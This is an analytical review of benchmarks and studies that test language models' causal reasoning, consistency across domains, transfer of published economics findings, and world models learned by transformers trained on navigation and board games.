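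The accuracy gap also doesn't show how often models contradict themselves, which requires comparing their answers pair by pair. With an average accuracy of 61.8% on one version and 54.2% on the other, models could have changed their answers on only 7.6% of the questions, always from right to wrong, or on as many as 84%, with 45.8% going from right to wrong and 38.2% from wrong to right.

### Separating correctness from consistency

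Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) provide measures for this in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*. An answer is externally valid if it is close enough to the truth. A set of answers is internally consistent if its values for quantities that must be equal in theory are close enough to each other. A reasoner can have both properties, either one, or neither, which gives four types. In the table below, I apply these types to the gain from treatment in the hospital and the gain from the advertisement in the magazine, where the true value of each is 0.10. I allow an error of 10%, as in the paper's experiment.

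| Type of reasoner | Gain reported for the hospital | Gain reported for the magazine | Models of this type in the paper's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.10 | 0.10 | o1 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.092 | 0.108 | GPT-4o with worked examples, nearly |
| Invalid but consistent | −0.14 | −0.14 | None |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.10 | −0.14 | Five others, and GPT-4o without worked examples |

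The second type cannot occur with strictly true-or-false questions, because two correct answers always agree. It can occur when answers only need to fall within a tolerance. For example, 0.092 and 0.108 are each within 8% of the true value but differ from each other by more than 15%. The third type is a reasoner with a stable bias. Maasch and colleagues imagine a model that doubles every estimate of a quantity, whichever route it takes to the estimate, and so correctly treats the routes as equivalent.

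The experiment uses a word problem about a party, where each guest is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. The experimenters asked a model many yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine is happy, and whether she would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. From the answers, they estimated how often one guest would be happy if another were happy, and unhappy if the other were not.

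Xinyu's happiness affects Yasmin's only through Celine's, so the probability for the whole path must equal the product of the probabilities for its two steps. If Xinyu's happiness makes the difference to Celine's with probability 0.5, and Celine's happiness makes the difference to Yasmin's with probability 0.4, then Xinyu's happiness must make the difference to Yasmin's with probability 0.2. A model whose direct answers imply 0.3 is inconsistent. Multiplying requires that one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy, which is true at this party.

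Of the seven models, only o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was both valid and consistent. After GPT-4o saw two worked examples, the products of its estimates for separate steps were nearly always within the tolerance, but its direct estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin never were. Someone who tested only the steps would therefore have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o understood the party.

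The party is a single toy problem, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Both routes to the answer also stay inside one story, so the experiment tests consistency between ways of asking rather than between domains. But the measures would work just as well for matched stories, where they would distinguish a model that compares raw recovery rates in every domain from one that does so only in some, such as magazines. Accuracy alone does not separate the two. The first model needs one correction, but for the second, someone has to find out which other domains are affected.

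### Newer models on CLadder

Recent reasoning models do about equally well on every version of CLadder. Clarke and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, answer all the original questions with a medium amount of written reasoning.

| Version of CLadder | Accuracy of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Everyday stories, easy | 94.2% |
| Everyday stories, hard | 94.5% |
| Nonsense words | 94.1% |
| Links that defy common sense | 95.2% |

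Each version has over 10,000 questions, so the gap of about one point between the highest and lowest scores, though small, is probably not due to chance. The model also did best on the links that defy common sense, where remembered facts should mislead it. If the easy everyday questions and the nonsense questions were matched one for one, the model's answers could disagree on at most 12% of the pairs, because any disagreement on a yes-or-no question requires at least one error. For the small models in *Caliper*, the limit was 84%.

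Clarke and colleagues nonetheless doubt that these models reason about causes, because CLadder contains shortcuts. Many questions about the effect of an action begin with two probabilities, and comparing them nearly always gives the answer, whatever the graph. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length and the order of the numbers, and it answered 87% of the questions correctly.

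This matters especially for consistency because the same shortcuts appear in every story. A model that has learned them will answer consistently about vaccines, penguins and nonsense words without having a causal model of any of them. Copies of CLadder have spread widely online since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think newer models have probably trained on some of them. They cite another group's report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLadder-style text unprompted.

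Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Deleting the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. When they deleted all the probabilities, which makes the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Knowledge of the stories might explain part of this, since someone who knows what vaccines do can often guess which way the effect runs. A good reasoner could sometimes guess a missing graph from the names and numbers, so the small drop after the first deletion is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than Clarke and colleagues suggest.

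The paper's own results also include evidence against the shortcut theory. On questions whose wording settles the answer, the random forest scored 100%, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 59%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%. If these models had absorbed CLadder's patterns from their training data, I would expect them to do best on these questions. Written reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 76% to 92%, which looks more like the result of calculation than of pattern recognition.

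GPT-5.2 provides the clearest example of variable names changing an answer. Clarke and colleagues asked it two questions, nearly identical apart from their variable names, 100 times each. The model answered one correctly every time and the other 8% of the time. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in the question it had always answered correctly reduced its accuracy to about zero. Random variation between runs can't explain differences that large.

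Those two questions were observational. They were about the overall probability of an outcome, like asking whether most of the hospital's patients recover. The answers show that GPT-5.2 can be inconsistent about a weighted average, but not necessarily about causes. The model also seems to have answered without extended reasoning. It got 75% of questions of this type right without extended reasoning and 99% with it, so the names could cause few errors when the model reasons at length.

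Good performance on CLadder did not carry over to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52% on it, with or without reasoning, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models' skills are specific to CLadder, but note that the models can't be using the same shortcuts as the random forest. It's odd that a model can answer more than 90% of CLadder's counterfactual questions correctly and do no better than chance on similar ones. The cause could be a real failure to transfer, a different convention about what the questions mean, or the instruction to answer in one word. Analyzing the wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations.

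### When the name is evidence

A good reasoner should not ignore variable names altogether, because knowledge of the subject should help settle questions that the data leave open. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested whether language models use names in this way. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, small tables of real measurements and asked them to predict a missing number, varying the names while holding the numbers fixed. The test included no questions about interventions.

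With five example rows, correct column names raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by 0.34 over no names. Names from the right field but on the wrong columns raised it by only 0.05, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.06. With 100 example rows, correct names added just 0.04, so the models relied on names mainly when data were scarce. Telling the models to consider causal relationships made practically no difference.

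Ma and colleagues also built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had equal values in every example, so only their names distinguished them. When they swapped the names, the relation the models predicted reversed. As they added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift roughly followed Bayes' rule.

In matched causal questions, the graph and the numbers are supposed to determine the answer. If changing a name changes the model's answer, either the model gave the name too much weight or the question was incomplete. For example, a model might treat the figures for a vaccine as a small sample and adjust them using background information about vaccines. That would be sensible in a real clinic but wrong in CLadder, where the stated probabilities are exact. The model would be giving the data too little weight,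 but it might still represent the causal structure correctly. Asking it to state the graph and the calculation as well as the answer would help distinguish this error from a mistake about the causal structure.

### False causes under invented names

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found no sign that causal errors become rarer when the names are invented, as they should if familiar names were the main source of error. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. The treatments included real drugs such as paracetamol, alternative medicines, placeholders such as "Medicine Y", and inventions such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder".

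Three models from 2024 rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never rated it zero, while Gemini did in about a fifth of cases. Ratings for invented and unnamed treatments were, if anything, slightly higher than for real ones. This resembles invalid but consistent reasoning, where the same mistake occurs whatever the subject.

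The rating scale may exaggerate the mistake. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers, and zero is at the end of the scale. The scenarios also included no treatments that worked, so we don't know whether models would have rated those higher. Zero may not be the right answer either, because if doctors gave the pill mainly to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would mean that it helped. The best answer might be that the data are inconclusive, which the scale did not allow. Even with these caveats, a rating of 76 is hard to defend.

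Carro and colleagues also mention earlier work by Nitish Joshi and others, who found that language models infer causes from the order in which events appear in a text. This kind of error, like the ratings for Glimber medicine, can occur even when the subject is unfamiliar.

### Causal traps

Newer models seem much better at rejecting false causal claims, at least when asked for a verdict in words. Chang tested models on 1,360 short scenarios from medicine, economics, history, sport and daily life. Each scenario describes a correlation, makes a causal claim about it, and contains a flaw such as a hidden common cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%, GPT-5.2 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.9%.

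The correct answer was always "no", so a model that rejects every causal claim, even that smoking causes cancer, would get a perfect score. Chang observes that Claude's correct answers showed "systematic doubt", but this test can't distinguish useful doubt from indiscriminate doubt. The low failure rates are good evidence that newer models no longer fall for obvious confusions of correlation and causation, but weaker evidence that they can tell real causes from false ones. Format also matters, since GPT-4 Turbo rejected seven in eight of these claims, while the models that Carro and colleagues tested seldom or never rated a useless treatment at zero.

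The errors were spread unevenly across subjects. Of the 42 scenarios that at least four of the six models Chang tested got wrong, 33 were about history. GPT-5.2 was more than 99% accurate in medicine but did worse in history, where it often accepted a single cause for a complex event. Chang suggests that historians tend to write about single causes, and that historical events can't be rerun with a control group.

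Part of the difference may come from the answer key. All six models failed the same six scenarios, but Chang flags three of these for review because the scenario itself describes a mechanism that supports the claim. In another, the models attributed hyperinflation in Weimar Germany to the government printing money to cover its deficits, which the answer key marks as a failure to consider survivorship bias. Chang concedes that their reasoning was incomplete rather than wrong. When the experimenter named the supposed bias, all six models changed their answer. Chang treats this as a successful correction, but it could also mean that they gave in to a criticism they should have rejected.

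The history scenarios differ from the medical ones in structure as well as subject, so GPT-5.2's record has two possible explanations. The model may apply a weaker standard of evidence to history, which would be an inconsistency across domains, or the history scenarios may contain harder flaws and worse labels. Rewriting the flaws from the history scenarios as medical cases, with the same evidence for and against each claim, would distinguish between these explanations.

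## Tests that carry a published finding into a new setting

In CLadder, changing the story should not change the answer. Published findings are harder to carry over, because an effect in one country or decade can disappear or reverse in another. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025; test revised 2026) uses results from economics and finance to test whether language models can tell when this happens.

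### How EconCausal works

Lee and colleagues started with 5,006 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in eight leading journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its causal claims as a treatment, an outcome and a sign. The sign is + or − for a statistically significant increase or decrease, "None" for no significant effect, and "Mixed" for effects that differ between groups or analyses. Lee and colleagues kept the claims that came from empirical papers and appeared in at least two of the three readings. Each claim includes a description, up to 100 words long, of where, when and among whom the study took place. Three other language models then scored the claims on six criteria, and filtering on these scores removed 27.3% of them, leaving 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

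Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 206 claims. They approved 83.5% of them, and 86.6% of those that passed the filter, so the final dataset probably still has a fair number of flawed entries. The sign was rarely the problem, as about 98% of the claims scored at least 2 out of 3 on that criterion.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model sees the description, treatment and outcome and predicts the sign. In the second, it also sees a finding from a related "source" study, including its sign, and predicts the sign in the "target" study. The third is the same as the second, except that the source sign is false and the model isn't told. To find related studies, Lee and colleagues looked for cases where one paper cited another and the two shared a subject code. A language model then judged whether the treatments and outcomes were comparable. This produced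 415 pairs, and with three false signs for each pair, the third task has 1,245 questions.

One source study used American data from 1955 to 2014 and found that government spending raises output. The target study concerns American government spending and stimulus payments, mostly between 1981 and 2008. GPT-5.2 answered + from the target description alone and gave the same answer after seeing the source finding. It still answered + when the source sign was changed to −, but it explained the negative result by pointing to the source study's assumptions about monetary and fiscal policy. The real study had found no negative result, so the explanation would have misinformed readers about it.

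### When the source finding helps and when it hurts

The source and target signs match in 291 of the 415 pairs and differ in 124. Lee and colleagues compared three conditions, with the following average accuracy across 19 models. (The 71.2% is arithmetic from the other two figures in its row.)

| What the model sees | Signs match | Signs differ | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target description only | 83.32% | 55.81% | 75.10% |
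| Target and an unrelated finding | 79.42% | 51.83% | 71.2% |
| Target and the related finding | 87.74% | 44.27% | 74.75% |

The related finding raises accuracy by 4.42 percentage points where the signs match and lowers it by 11.54 where they differ. If m is the share of cases where they differ, the gain and the loss cancel when

4.42 × (1 − m) = 11.54 × m,

which gives m = 4.42 / 15.96, or about 28%. Above that share, showing these models the source finding does net harm. The break-even figure is arithmetic from the averages, not a result in the paper, and it assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as the share changes. In EconCausal the signs differ in 29.9% of pairs, just above the break-even point, and overall accuracy is about a third of a point lower with the source than without it. A difference that small could easily be chance.

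Most of the gap between 87.74% and 44.27% is there before the models see any source, so over-transfer can explain only the rest. The targets in the second group are harder, with an accuracy of 55.81% from the description alone. Models gave the source study's sign in about 28% of these cases without having seen it. Showing them the source raised this to 44%, so the measured over-transfer is about 16 points.

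Even a perfect reasoner would lose some accuracy on pairs selected because the source is misleading. Someone who knew nothing about economics and always copied the source sign would get all of those pairs wrong, but would still be right 70.12% of the time overall, more often than five of the 19 models, including GPT-4o. The models' weakness is that they got no overall benefit from a finding that usually gives the correct sign.

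Adding an unrelated finding to the prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups. Compared with that condition, the related finding raised overall accuracy by 3.6 points, and the break-even share would be about 52%. This suggests that the models did get useful information from the related study, but the drop from having any extra finding in the prompt cancelled out the gain.

The averages also hide large differences between models.

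| Model | All pairs | Signs differ | False source sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.4% | 47.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 13.7% | 28.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini have the same overall score, but GPT-4o mini does much worse on pairs where the signs differ. It gets about 97% of the matching pairs right, as expected of a model that mostly copies the published sign. Newer models, the latest from early 2026, generally do better when the signs differ, so current systems may over-transfer less than the average suggests.

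### False signs

The third task provides cleaner evidence that the source sign influences the answer, because the three versions of each question use the same two studies and differ only in the sign. Average accuracy was 58.66%. In 48.82% of cases, a model gave different answers to the three versions. Some of that is random variation, since each model answered each version only once. But the models' answers matched the false sign 32.29% of the time, compared with 17.01% when Lee and colleagues shuffled the signs among the three versions.

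The models weren't obviously wrong to be influenced. If a reliable-looking study reports a negative effect, a reasonable person will think a negative effect elsewhere is more likely. Three economists who each answered ten questions per task did worse here than the proprietary models, scoring 23.3% against 50.3% on the same questions. On the second task, the economists scored 70.0% and the proprietary models 68.9%. Where the signs differed, the economists scored 47.2% and the proprietary models 36.3%. With only 30 human answers per task, these comparisons can't establish who is better, but they suggest that it is strange to expect a reasoner to resist false evidence it has no way to check.

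Longer written reasoning helped GPT-5.2 on CLadder, but it did not reliably help here. Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models from low to high and switched on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, testing them on subsets of 100 questions. Accuracy with false signs fell by 9.7 points on average, and accuracy with true signs barely changed. A model that thinks longer may find more reasons why the false result makes sense, as GPT-5.2 did with government spending.

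### Why two studies may disagree

Errors on the 124 mismatched pairs count as over-transfer only if the effect really differs between the two settings, and noise alone can produce different signs. If two studies measure the same effect and each has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that only one reports a significant effect is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. That is higher than the share of mismatched pairs in EconCausal, but noise probably explains far fewer mismatches than this calculation suggests, because leading journals publish few nonsignificant results.

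In 50 of the 124 pairs, the two results are significant effects in opposite directions, which chance is a poor explanation for. The source finding lowered accuracy by 17.26 points on these pairs. On the other 74, where at least one result is None or Mixed, the drop works out to about 7.7 points. Over-transfer was therefore larger where the disagreement is more likely to be real.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the two studies might still differ in design rather than context, for example by defining the outcome differently or comparing different groups. The instructions for judging comparability also don't explicitly ask whether the treatments run in the same direction. A study of a tax rise and a study of a tax cut could report opposite signs and agree perfectly, and a model that copied the sign would have misread the question rather than misjudged the context. The three economists reviewed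 ten candidate pairs and agreed with the language model's decision on eight. Stricter matching left 170 pairs and did not improve the proprietary models' accuracy on mismatched pairs, which was 46.4%, compared with 50.7% on the full set.

Sometimes the information given can't settle the answer. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) points out that there are often fewer study sites than site-level factors that could change the effect. Suppose a policy has an effect of 4 in a region with weak enforcement and weak unions, and 10 in a region with strong enforcement and strong unions. In a third region with strong enforcement and weak unions, the effect would be 10 if only enforcement matters and 4 if only unions matter. Even perfect measurements in the first two regions would not show which factor matters. EconCausal provides one source study, the sign of the effect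 but not its size, and a short description, which is much less than the transport formula needs. None of its four labels means "cannot tell".

Models may not answer "Unknown" even when they lack the description. When Lee and colleagues removed the description from the first task and added an "Unknown" option, GPT-4o chose that option for only 6.8% of economics questions and 9.4% of finance questions. Across all 19 models, adding the description raised accuracy on the target studies from 67.96% to 73.61%, but extending it from 100 to 300 words raised accuracy on the second task by less than a percentage point.

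### Nonsignificant effects

Averaged across the tasks, models correctly identified only 19.16% of nonsignificant effects, compared with 77.58% of positive ones. The label for a nonsignificant effect, "None", means that the study didn't detect an effect, which can happen even when the treatment has one. A study will almost certainly detect a true effect of 2 if the standard error is 0.5, but will usually miss it if the standard error is 1.5. To predict "None", a model therefore has to guess how precise the study was, which is a different skill from knowing what the treatment does. The low score could mean that models are too ready to expect an effect, or that they are bad at guessing a study's precision.

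Showing that an effect is close to zero takes a large study. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for the sample size required. A study with two equal groups needs more than about 540 participants in each to show that an effect is within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, even if its estimate is exactly zero. So if a model predicts a positive effect where a small study found none, the benchmark could mark a correct prediction as wrong.

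### Whether the models remember the papers

A model trained on the target paper can recall the answer instead of transferring the finding. Lee and colleagues tested for this by asking models to identify the paper behind each of 68 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 77.9% of them. The average was 22.7% for proprietary models and 0.6% for open ones. Models were not reliably more accurate on papers they could identify, but 68 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. A model could also recall a result but not its source.

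Another 101 pairs use target papers from after August 2025. Average accuracy fell only from 74.75% to 72.17% on these pairs, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results. It may explain some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, since Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, below that of Claude Opus 4.6 and the small open model Qwen3 32B. The newer pairs also cover different topics and journals, and with 101 questions a difference of a few points between models means little. Still, Gemini's 80.6% on the original mismatched pairs is weaker evidence of good causal judgment than it first appears.

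### Findings that divide economists by ideology

A model may also rely on a general expectation about what kinds of policy work. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, examines this. For each of the 10,490 findings, four language models were asked, without seeing the result, which sign an intervention-oriented economist and a market-oriented economist would each expect. The first favours government action to correct market failures, and the second favours markets and limited government. For example, a market-oriented economist would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while an intervention-oriented one might expect employment to stay about the same.

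The expected signs differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation in 507 of these and the market-oriented one in 371. Two economists each reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted more than 93% of them. Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the published signs from the descriptions, as in EconCausal's first task.

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention than when it favoured markets. Proprietary models averaged 72.5% on the pro-intervention findings and 64.1% on the pro-market ones, while open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the pro-market findings. The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade, where there were few findings. After Lee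 and colleagues matched the two groups of findings by topic and estimated difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models fell from 10.5 points to 9.5.

A model with no ideological leaning beyond what it had learned from the literature could produce much the same gap. In this dataset, 57.7% of the results favour intervention. A model that can answer some questions correctly and guesses on the rest, choosing the intervention-oriented sign 57.7% of the time, would do better on intervention-oriented findings because it guesses that sign more often. If its overall accuracy matched that of the proprietary models, its gap would be about 10 points, compared with their actual 8.5. At the open models' accuracy, its gap would be about 13 points, compared with their actual 14.2. This calculation ignores answers of None or Mixed, which match neither viewpoint. Matching for difficulty doesn't address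 this explanation, because the model would guess the same way on matched questions.

The direction of the errors is more informative. Lee and colleagues subtract market-leaning errors from intervention-leaning ones and divide by the total number of errors. The imaginary model would score zero. The proprietary models averaged +2.3% and the open models +7.3%. Individual scores ranged from −10.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to +16.9% for Qwen3 8B. So the average model seems to lean towards intervention only slightly more than the published results do. Lee and colleagues caution that the pattern may partly reflect which questions economists study and which results journals publish.

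Even if the models' expectations fairly summarize the literature, users are still more likely to get a wrong answer about a healthcare policy that works as market-oriented economists expect than about one that works the opposite way. Showing a model one related finding did not reliably fix this.

### Other social sciences

No equally direct test seems to exist in psychology or political science, where most studies test models' predictions of one experiment at a time. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, but were less accurate when the experiments involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's predictions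 correlated strongly with the effects in 70 survey experiments, but were too large on average. All 70 experiments took place in the United States, so the results don't show whether the predictions would change appropriately for another country.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed those 70 experiments and found that agreement with human results can overstate how well a model predicts them. GPT-4's prediction was statistically equivalent to the human effect, within 0.20 standard deviations, in 58 of 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero would have passed this test in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. But GPT-4 passed 16 comparisons where predicting zero failed, and a simulation that didn't respond to the treatments would have passed only one or two of those. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained information about the effects, but the number of passes was a poor measure of it.

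Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, come closest to a cross-country test. They had three small, older models simulate the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries to 11 messages about climate change. The simulated answers were about as close to people's real answers as the predictions of standard regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. Errors in the effects also varied much more between countries than errors in the answers, and the countries with the most realistic answers did not reliably have the most accurate effect estimates.

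Li and Ji's data would allow a good test of over-transfer, in which models are given results from some countries and asked to predict the rest. The messages and questions were shared across countries, which removes most of the design differences that complicate EconCausal. Li and Ji did not run this test, but their results suggest a related mistake within countries. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action among the human participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in the simulated data, even though the models answered the two sets of questions separately. When Li and Ji reversed the messages' arguments, the predicted effects on belief generally fell, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. The models appear to have partly inferred what people would do from what they would say they believe.

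## Models trained from scratch on a world whose rules are known

Researchers who test models with published findings can't be sure what the true effect is in the new setting, or what the model had already read about it. Some avoid both problems by training their own models on a small artificial world, such as a street map, a board game or a simulated solar system. They know every possible state of that world and every rule for moving between states, and they choose all the training data. This lets them check whether a model that predicts well has learned the states or predicts in some other way.

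A version of the hospital and magazine problem also arises in such a world. Two drivers can reach the same street corner by different routes, just as two stories can describe the same causal structure. The same turns are then open to both drivers, so a model is inconsistent if it allows a turn after one route but not after the other.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The simplest check is whether the model's predicted next move is legal, but a model can do well on this check without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible states. In those states, a program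 that ignores the board and picks columns at random always makes a legal move.

The program's errors show up only over longer sequences of moves. An empty column and a column with 999 discs both accept one more disc, but only the empty column accepts two. John Myhill and Anil Nerode's theorem shows that if two states really differ in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

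Vafa and colleagues base two tests on this theorem. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

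### Manhattan from taxi rides

For the street map, the team generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The team trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction.

One model was trained only on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes across maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of the test trips, none of which had appeared in training. The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

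| Training routes | Legal next direction | Current intersection readable from the network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions between states that match real differences, and recall is the share of real differences that the model captures. A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures. The third column comes from a linear function that computes the driver's location from the network's internal activity. So a network can contain the location in an easily readable form and still treat two routes to that location differently.

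In the strict compression test, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if it rules out even one of them after the other route. When the model fails on a pair of routes, it probably treats many continuations inconsistently, because Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference. If the failures came from very rare errors, taking fewer samples would reduce them sharply. Suppose each continuation has 50 turns and the model is inconsistent on one turn in 2,000. It would then fail about 53% of the time with 30 samples, which could explain a score of 0.50, but only about 22% of the time with 10.

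The 1% threshold may also be a weakness, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a contradiction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids such thresholds.

### Invented streets and detours

To picture the random-walk model's errors, the researchers had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places, then drew a map to fit them. The drawing program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route took an impossible turn. The map has streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. These errors don't look like random slips in copying out a correct map, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real Manhattan.

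The invented streets come partly from the drawing method, which forces every route onto one map. The model may not have a single map, even a wrong one. When the researchers chose trips between places picked evenly from the whole map, instead of following the taxi data, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%.

Detours caused more trouble. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid when the replacement was random.

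| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% per step | 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes of that length would have no detour. The success rate dropped to 69%, almost exactly that share, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined the route.

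A model trained only on shortest routes has no examples of detours, so its failure after one is partly due to unfamiliar input. The random-walk model was trained on many wandering routes. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and had about 40 times as much data, but size alone doesn't explain its success, because the traffic model was just as large and did badly. An agent with a correct map would not need training on detours. As with the two-row lookup table for the two cities, good results on familiar cases did not require knowledge of the structure behind them.

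The random-walk model complicates the link between consistency and reliability. It failed the compression test half the time, yet it handled routes even when every other turn was a detour. Its near-perfect distinction scores match this robustness better than its compression score does.

### What the press reported, and what it left out

The team tested navigation with small transformers trained only on directions. It used GPT-4 only in a separate test with seating puzzles, and it did not test Claude. Press accounts blur these distinctions. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* wrongly attributes the navigation results to language models "like GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus". It also reports that all the navigation models failed when detours appeared, but the random-walk model did not.

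Live Science quotes Keyon Vafa saying that closing 1% of streets cuts accuracy to 67%. That number comes from an earlier version of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, and the experiment interfered with 1% of turns rather than closing streets. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* attributes the Connect Four result to a transformer, but the paper's example is an imaginary program that picks columns at random.

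The seating puzzles test language models. Each puzzle places three people in three seats, using statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it passed the compression test 21% of the time. The other language models scored between 8% and 53%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

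Kenneth Li and others had trained two transformers to predict moves in the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on artificially generated games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, and random detours at a rate of 1% cut its share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%. The other model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 96% of its games were fully legal at every detour rate tested. A transformer can therefore learn to treat different histories of the same position alike, at least in its choice of legal moves.

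### Testing what a model learns easily

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a trained model learns a new task. Any learner with only a few examples has to guess the remaining cases, and its tendency to guess one way rather than another is its inductive bias. For example, a physicist who sees a few measurements of force will look for a rule involving masses and distances. Similarly, a model that has learned the states of its world should base its guesses on those states.

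In their test, the inductive bias probe, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different labelled datasets, starting from the original model each time. The score for respecting state is the proportion of pairs of inputs in the same state that get the same prediction. The score for distinguishing state is the proportion of pairs in different states that get different predictions.

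Suppose routes A and B end at a library, and routes C and D end at a station. A researcher fine-tunes the model four times, once for each way of labelling the two places, using other routes as examples. The model then makes these predictions:

| Labels (library, station) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

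A and B agree in three of the four runs, and so do C and D, so the score for respecting state is 6/8 = 0.75. The other four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) mix the two places. In the four runs, 4, 2, 2 and 4 of these pairs agree, or 12 out of 16, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

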